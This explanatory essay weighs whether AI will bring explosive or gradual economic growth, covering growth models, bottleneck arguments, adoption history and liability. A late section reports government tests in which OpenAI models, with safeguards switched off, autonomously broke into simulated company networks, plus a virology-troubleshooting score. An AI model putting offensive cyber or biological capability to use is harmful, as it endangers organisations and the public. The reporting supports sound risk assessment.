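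Davidson thinks a single theory can explain both the long acceleration of economic growth and the steady growth that followed. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an ever larger population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. AGI could restore the loop, because a company can use its profits to buy chips that run more AI workers.

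### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs that this was already happening. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, which he revised in 2017, the economy uses labor and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. Output grows at the rate

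g(Y) = s × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − s) × g(L)

where K is the amount of capital, A its quality, L labor, and s capital's share of income. What happens to s depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Below one, labor becomes the limiting factor and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. Above one, s rises toward 100%, and growth accelerates because the economy is using capital to make more capital. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth runs away after about 70 years. Wages soar too in that simulation, even as labor's share shrinks to almost nothing.

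Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
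| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominance |
| Unmeasured gains from computing that show up in other industries | No |

The 80% mark matters because growth in Nordhaus's simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and was probably at least a century away.

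The results are good evidence against a singularity that was already building gradually in 2015. They are much weaker evidence against one that begins when AI becomes able to replace workers outright, since the economy of 2015 would have looked the same whether or not that was coming. The projections also assume that capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, but a singularity would be a change in that pace. The data also end before the AI boom. Albrecht mentions that the largest cloud companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, which is directly relevant to the test of information capital.

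Nordhaus himself warns against treating AI like the steam engine. He points out that cutting the number of pilots in a cockpit from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to zero raises output per pilot without limit.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have their own example of why it is risky to extend past patterns. In the 1960s, they had data showing that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and many thought governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. When governments let inflation rise, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices. By the 1970s, several countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

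In 1976, Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago drew the general lesson that a statistical pattern reflects how people behave under a particular set of rules, so it can disappear when the rules change and people respond. He proposed building models on things that policy changes don't affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology.

Lucas was writing about government policy, so his critique applies to AI only by analogy. But AGI would change technology, one of the things his remedy takes as fixed. The 2% record comes from a period when people did the research and extra output did not produce extra researchers, and the record on jobs comes from a period when each new kind of work needed people. Both records remain good guides to an economy in which AI does part of what people do, but AGI would remove the conditions that produced them.

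The critique also applies to people who extrapolate acceleration. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They chose the date as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. But Gibbs (2026) recounts in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the curve gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. Then it failed because people chose to have fewer children.

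Kremer started from much the same pattern as von Foerster but also offered an explanation for it. In the fuller version of his model, population growth slows once people become rich enough. He published in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible, so he didn't forecast it. But his model, unlike von Foerster's, identifies what has to change for the acceleration to stop. For AGI, the corresponding question is whether machines can take over every task that growth depends on, or whether a few tasks that still need people will limit growth.

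## Do bottlenecks keep AI-driven growth gradual?

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why orchestras and theaters were always short of money. A string quartet still needs four players and about half an hour to perform a piece by Haydn, as it did in the eighteenth century. Factory workers, meanwhile, had come to produce far more, so factories could pay higher wages. Concert halls had to raise musicians' pay too, or musicians would leave for better-paid work, so concerts grew more expensive.

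In 1967 Baumol applied the same reasoning to a whole economy. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between making cars and giving concerts, each worker produces one unit, and people want equal numbers of both. If productivity in the car factory doubles, 33 workers can make 67 cars while the other 67 give 67 concerts, so output rises by a third. A second doubling raises output by 20%, and a third by only 11%. Growth slows even though the factory keeps improving at the same rate, because nearly everyone ends up in the work that doesn't improve. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and slow the whole economy's growth.

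Farming is a large-scale example of this effect. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and under 2% are now. Farms became so productive that farming shrank to a tiny share of the economy, and doubling its productivity again would barely affect growth. When economists hear that AI will make software or legal research almost free, they tend to expect that work to shrink as a share of the economy too, so that further improvements add little to growth.

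### How high is the ceiling?

Baumol's cars and concerts come in fixed proportions, but people usually switch to some extent toward whatever gets cheaper. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = [w₁ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of two tasks, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. Start with one unit of each task, so that Y is also one. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and the formula becomes

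Y = 1 / (w₁/X₁ + w₂/X₂)

If AI can do unlimited amounts of the first task, the first fraction shrinks to zero. With equal weights, output is then 1/0.5, so unlimited productivity in half the economy only doubles output. If the automated task has a weight of 0.9, the ceiling is 1/0.1, or tenfold. Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a program can't be sped up, the program can run at most ten times as fast.

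The general ceiling is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the automated task's share of spending at the start. It is very sensitive to σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if AI automates half of spending | Ceiling if AI automates nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | None | None |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this formula to ask what would happen if AI did everything that software does today, with infinite productivity. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so output would rise by about 2% if σ is 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work this way, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple if σ is 0.75.

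The right value is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and mentions estimates above and below one. All of these figures come from economies in which machines did only some of the work.

The ceilings also hold the human task fixed at one unit, although automation frees workers to move into it. If people initially do all the work, split evenly between two equal tasks, and AI takes over the first, everyone can do the second. The amount of the second task then doubles, and total output rises fourfold instead of twofold. When the automated task has a weight of 0.9, the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. These higher ceilings require a former accountant to be as good at nursing as today's nurses, which won't be true for years, if ever, so the realistic ceiling is somewhere between the lower and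 higher figures.

A ceiling on output also doesn't determine how fast the economy approaches it. If output rose tenfold in 15 years and then stopped, it would have grown by an average of 16.6% a year before stopping. An economy with a permanent bottleneck could therefore still grow explosively for a decade or two, so anyone who expects gradual growth needs a separate argument about speed.

### Acemoglu's estimate

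Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* was for a while the best-known argument of that kind. It relies on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in total factor productivity = sum over industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's productivity gain)

In an efficient economy, prices reflect what resources are worth elsewhere. If something accounts for 5% of GDP, cutting its cost by 1% therefore frees resources worth 0.05% of GDP, wherever they are used next.

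The theorem is exact only for small changes. In the earlier example of two equal tasks, with σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, a 1% rise in one task's productivity raises output by about 0.5%, which matches the theorem. If that task's productivity rises tenfold, extending the theorem gives 3.2 times the output, while the production function gives 2.3 times. The theorem therefore overstates the gains from large improvements to a fixed set of tasks when those tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But it also leaves out any effect of AI on research, so it could greatly understate the total gains.

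Acemoglu applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries, in three steps:

1. AI can affect about 19.9% of tasks in the American economy, and within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.
2. AI saves about 27% of the labor cost of such a task. Labor is only part of the cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
3. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year.

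He then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is fine, but his inputs describe the AI of 2023. The cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots in writing and customer service, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. If AI could do half of all tasks and halve their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel reached their higher estimate by questioning some of Acemoglu's inputs. Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* compares his figure with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 points a year, which is about twenty times as much over the decade. It concludes that the gap comes from the assumptions and is "not really about AI". Some of those assumptions are about how many tasks AI can do and how cheaply, so that conclusion goes too far.

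So far the measured effect on output has been small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, largely because the equipment is imported. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to 0.6%, all of it from spending. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs debatable. Acemoglu's number could still prove right for the early years, although AI can now do far more than he assumed.

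### Can automation speed itself up?

Hulten's theorem treats automation as a single gain, but automation can also help people discover how to automate more. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones focus on this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another and machines gradually take over more of them. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay constant forever, which would explain how a century of automation coexisted with 2% growth. This result depends on some essential tasks staying with people. If AI takes over every task in both production and research, growth can explode.

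In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The two cost the same then, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in the American data. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost.

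To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in American private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

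They then run the model forward with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Whether machines eventually do all tasks or all but 3% of them makes almost no visible difference for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario and objects that even this is too slow, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

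That objection goes to the heart of the model. When capital's share of income is steady, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply

growth in income per person ≈ growth in people's own productivity + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the rate at which the set of human tasks shrinks. It has shrunk by about 1.7% a year since 1950, and the fast version starts at 4%. At 1.7% a year, the set takes about 40 years to halve. If AI halved it in five years, x would be about 14%, and with σ still at 0.3 the formula would give growth of roughly 20% a year. Investment would have to keep pace with automation for this to happen, which is a lot to ask in five years. Still, low substitution alone doesn't make growth slow in this model. The slow result also needs automation to continue at something like its historical pace.

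This may help explain why other models give such different answers. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which surprised the researchers who built the model. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, found that standard growth theory often predicts explosive growth by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's work that the effects on total growth will look modest for years. Asterisk observes that Jones and Tonetti's paper supports both growth that accelerates toward infinity and business as usual, depending on the assumptions, so it gives neither camp much reason to change its mind. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds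 that weak links may delay the gains but bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain.

### Software that improves software

Jones and Tonetti also make the important assumption that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so in their model AI cannot automate research faster than it automates work such as plumbing. But AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, which AI already does well.

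The simplest model of an intelligence explosion starts from the quality of AI software, A, and the amount of research effort, R:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the research.

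Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional way to find out which is larger is to look at history. If software quality has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the loop should explode. But that history comes from a research workforce that grew over years. A million AI researchers who start on the same day may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same results. They would also share a limited supply of chips, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that limits on computing power for experiments, or on training data, may slow progress in software. Benjamin Jones (2025) makes the same point about research in general, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes as steps that are hard to improve limiting how much AI can help produce ideas.

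*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several kinds of research that help each other. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also funds more research. Each loop might be too weak to cause explosive growth alone, but together they can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

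The six-year figure comes from a simple simulation that assumes software research is fully automated. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. The figure is about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. The feedback loop most likely to sustain acceleration therefore depends on factories, which take years to build.

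In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published some direct evidence about the software loop in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

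A doubling of pace is hard to reconcile with any model in which AI speeds up research only as fast as it spreads through the economy. But it doesn't show that λ is larger than β, because progress could double in speed when AI takes over much of the coding and then level off as chips become the limit. METR also measured capability rather than economic output, and AI can become twice as good at programming without increasing the number of houses built.

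### Moll and Imas's five conditions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) make the most developed recent case for gradual growth. They think AI capabilities are already exploding, and they accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive economic growth. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many workers to run it, but automation removes that limit. However, they deny that growth will explode in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider annual growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

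They ask readers to think first about how rich people will be. Their baseline is an economy that doubles in 15 years, which means growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the American norm. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This calculation is a useful check on anyone who proposes a figure like 20% without noticing what it implies, but it can't show that the implication is false.

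Double-digit growth, they argue, requires five conditions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting their spending to messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
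5. Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

The second condition is the Baumol effect. The first and third are about speed and spending, and they matter because full automation alone does not guarantee double-digit growth. Once machines do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the economy invests 20% of its output, needs $2.50 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and loses 5% of its capital a year to wear. Output would then grow by 20/2.5 − 5 = 3% a year. Reaching 10% would take either an investment rate of 37.5% or machines that get about 7% more productive each year.

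But Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five conditions must hold. An economy can grow very fast for several years while a powerful technology spreads through it, even if research never explodes. The conditions also tend to hold or fail together, because an AI that can automate research is also likely to help engineers build the robots that automate everything else. If each condition has a 70% chance, the chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the 17% it would be if they were independent.

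Moll has bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms, under which his side wins unless American GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't qualify. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 on fast growth, against $40,000 from Moll and $200,000 from Andrew Ho. The fast-growth side gains on average only if its chance of winning is above 20%, so someone who thought explosive growth had a 15% chance would still have reason to join Moll. The bet also uses a higher bar than the essay. If growth peaked at 12% in 2032, Moll would win the bet even though his argument had been refuted.

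### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. The Anthropic Institute published the model in September 2026. Korinek, its lead author, is now Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). He wrote the paper with Charles Jones of Stanford and with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* credits the company's economics team with building the model. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how people imagine AI's effects, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's.

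| Scenario | American GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other results by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Growth less than half a point higher; unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive occupations down by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth of 15% a year; nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed; labor's share of income down from 60% to 45% |

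In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so the name "extreme" isn't evidence that this one is unlikely. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they fed the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

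The extreme scenario counts against Moll and Imas's list. Growth reaches 15% even though robotics doesn't advance rapidly and AI's help with research raises labor productivity by well under 1%. Nearly all of the growth comes from AI taking over office work quickly and getting much better at it. In this model, fast automation and heavy use of AI are enough for double-digit growth, at least for a while, without the fifth condition.

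The small contribution from research results partly from how Korinek and colleagues built the model. They left out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they say that the model therefore cannot generate a singularity and that its research effects are probably a lower bound. They also left out catastrophic risks. These omissions are reasonable for the years to 2030, but the result does not show that automated research matters little.

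### Which bottlenecks will last?

People will keep doing some tasks because customers want a human to do them. Jones and Tonetti list professional sports, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building among the work that people will probably do for decades. Fans want to watch people play, so a better robot wouldn't replace the players, but the building's owner only wants the lights to work. The electrician is a bottleneck only until someone builds a robot that can do wiring inside walls, and Jones and Tonetti's model isn't based on any special information about when that will be.

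Scarce materials and slow physical processes are harder to get around. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia can't finish until its participants grow old, however clever its designers are. Mines and power lines take years to build even when everyone knows how to build them. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economist at the end of the 1960s could have forecast that the coming internet, cheaper travel and better finance would double growth, but American growth slumped after 1970. Each new tool helped with some part of production, but the other parts still took as long as before.

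The bottleneck argument is circular if it rests on the assumption that AI will never do the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic case, 3% of tasks stay human forever by assumption. They are open about this, and call the choice a way of staying agnostic. But a commentator who cites the result as proof that growth must stay slow is only repeating the assumption. Multiplying AI's effects by software's 2% share of the economy is circular too, because that share reflects what software does now, and the dispute is about how much more it will do.

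The Baumol effect also gives people a reason to remove bottlenecks. If a shortage of electricians limits construction, their wages rise, and a company could earn more by building a robot electrician. In Jones and Tonetti's model, rising wages lead firms to automate the next task. This incentive doesn't remove bottlenecks in sports and removes them only slowly in mining, but it makes a fixed list of human tasks a poor guide to the economy of 2045.

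For the next few years, the case for gradual growth is fairly strong. AI is much better at computer work than at physical work, and most of what people buy still depends on physical labor, materials and buildings. It is harder to be as confident about Moll and Imas's horizon of 10 to 15 years, because that is long enough for automated research to speed up robotics. The models that exclude this possibility either keep automation near its historical pace or leave out the feedback loop from automated research.

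## Does slow adoption limit the danger?

An AI that can do a job has no effect on the economy until somebody uses it for that job. Economists expect AI to take decades to spread into ordinary use, and they have good historical reasons to. Many of them find this reassuring because slow change gives people time to notice what is going wrong, but people will have that time only if the dangerous uses of AI spread as slowly as the ordinary ones.

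### The electric motor

Thomas Edison made a practical light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. Yet only 3% of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to work by the economic historian Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories were also slow to adopt electricity, with electric motors supplying less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1900 and not reaching half until about 1920.

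David explained the delay in a 1990 article. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand close to the engine, regardless of the order of the work. HNN, a history website, describes how factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else. Productivity barely improved. The gains came once every machine had its own small motor, a setup engineers called unit drive. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that architects could then do without the shafts and design lighter, single-story buildings, and managers lined up the machines there in the order of the work. Workers could now start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

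Owners had little reason to knock down steam-driven factories that still worked, so much of the change came only as old buildings wore out. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the speed-up to electric motors.

David was trying to explain the Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David suggested that offices were still at the stage of swapping one engine for another, and he turned out to be broadly right. Growth in American output per hour roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to about 3% a year, but the boom lasted only about a decade. Robert Gordon, whose view Kishtainy (2025) describes in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks that inventions as valuable as electric light and running water have become harder to find. In a technology's early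 years, the statistics look much the same whether its benefits are delayed or small.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned David's story into a theory of measurement, which they named the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten workers have produced something valuable, a better way of working, but statisticians don't count it:

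measured productivity = output ÷ workers = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9

true productivity = (output + uncounted investment) ÷ workers = (90 + 10) ÷ 100 = 1

When the ten return to their old jobs and the firm makes 130 units, measured productivity goes from 0.9 to 1.3. On a chart, the dip and later rise look like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure when this kind of investment in computers and software is counted.

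The theory is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because its effect on productivity is still small. But it can also be used to explain away failure, since a firm that wastes ten workers on a useless project has the same dip in productivity.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They separate stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use a product. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model,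 a legal research tool built on it, and the effort to persuade law firms to use the tool.

Different obstacles slow each stage. In remarks that O'Reilly reproduces, Narayanan says that people expect software to do the same thing every time, and that companies are still working out how to build dependable products from unreliable models. Organizations and laws have to change as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. They therefore expect gradual effects even if AI improves rapidly, and they don't think a disappointing new model should persuade people of their view.

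Their case for safety is mostly separate from their economics. They argue that people can keep control of AI without first working out how to give it the right aims, and they write that a reader could coherently accept their economics and reject this argument. A commentator who infers safety directly from slow adoption goes further than they do.

Their framework does connect adoption to risk in one way. They write that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. One possible reason to doubt the continuity is that an AI that writes software can do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, while an electric motor could not redesign the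 factory around itself.

### How fast is AI spreading?

AI has gained users faster than computers or the internet did. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The figures were about 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet three years after each reached the mass market. Part of the difference is cost, since a computer in 1984 was a major purchase, while ChatGPT ran on devices that people already owned.

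Most people's use is shallow, though. Narayanan's slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it took up only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Bick and his colleagues estimated the share of work hours at nearly 6% by August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix. They note that social networks are of little use until your friends join, and that Netflix required a subscription. The chart also leaves out the following year, in which ChatGPT apparently grew to only 200 million users.

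Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. Around the start of 2026, a little under a fifth of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used it. In September, Lambert wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life". In November, Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, described people's adoption of AI as so normal that it was boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026).

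Software is the exception to slow adoption. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, mentions that Spotify's co-chief executive said the company's best developers no longer wrote code. Programs are easy to test and need no new buildings, so developers can adopt a better model with little delay.

Some barriers to adoption are also lower than they look. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI had its software choose the model automatically. Improving the product increased use without users needing years to learn new habits.

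### Do institutions adapt in time?

Economists who expect slow diffusion usually expect institutions to use the time to reduce the danger. Customers avoid a product that has hurt people, so its price falls. Victims sue, which gives the maker a reason to be careful. Insurers charge reckless firms more, and engineers write new standards after accidents. Governments make some of those standards compulsory, though an economist who distrusts regulators will rely more on courts and insurers. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop most doctors from letting a chatbot make their decisions.

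All of this worked for steam boilers. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded and killed more than a thousand people. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, but the American Society of Mechanical Engineers didn't publish a national code until 1915, fifty years after the *Sultana* disaster. Explosions became rare even though engineers were using higher pressures.

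The same institutions failed with leaded gasoline. American filling stations began selling it in 1923, and the danger was known by 1924, when several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Unlike a boiler explosion, which has an obvious cause and owner, car exhaust did a little harm to each of millions of children. No parent could show which company was responsible, so families had nobody to sue and insurers had no liability to price.

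An AI catastrophe would be visible enough, but liability could still be a weak deterrent because the damage could exceed what the responsible company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Learning from accidents also requires survivors who can still change the rules. Boilermakers had thousands of explosions to learn from, and each one left nearly all of society intact.

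### Harm without wide adoption

One attacker with a capable model can break into a computer network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can do this on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

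AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result doesn't show that a customer could break into a real company with the public version. But it does show how little this ability depends on adoption. In eight months, the best models went from sometimes finishing an easy network to always finishing a hard one, and no firm had to reorganize for that to happen. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)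 responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

Real attackers are adopting AI too. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen this rise across several sectors since September and attributed it largely to freely available hacking software and cheap AI models. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, experts had found record numbers of software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. So the evidence of harm is recent and still limited.

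Slow adoption can even make this danger worse. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an AI agent change its live systems needs tests, approvals and someone accountable for outages, while a criminal needs none of these. The obstacles that economists expect to slow change apply mostly to organizations that follow rules.

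Biological misuse, the route that worries Smith most, might likewise require only a few people. He is more worried than in 2023 because of what AI can now do, not how many people use it. Coding agents can run a long project and operate software-controlled equipment. He quotes a report on a test of virology lab troubleshooting, in which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Doing the lab work is harder than answering questions and remains a serious obstacle. Smith, who says he is no expert in biology, expects that obstacle to shrink because labs that automate will outcompete those that keep people involved.

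Another of Smith's scenarios does depend on wide adoption. Nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it before long. If that software then stopped working, people could begin to starve within weeks, and there might be too few programmers left to repair it. In a randomized trial by Anthropic, developers who learned a new coding tool with AI assistance scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who worked by hand. Smith ranks this scenario below biological attack because he expects there to be many competing AIs, so people could use one to fix what another had broken. Slow adoption would reduce this risk, as it would the risk of a gradual loss of human influence.

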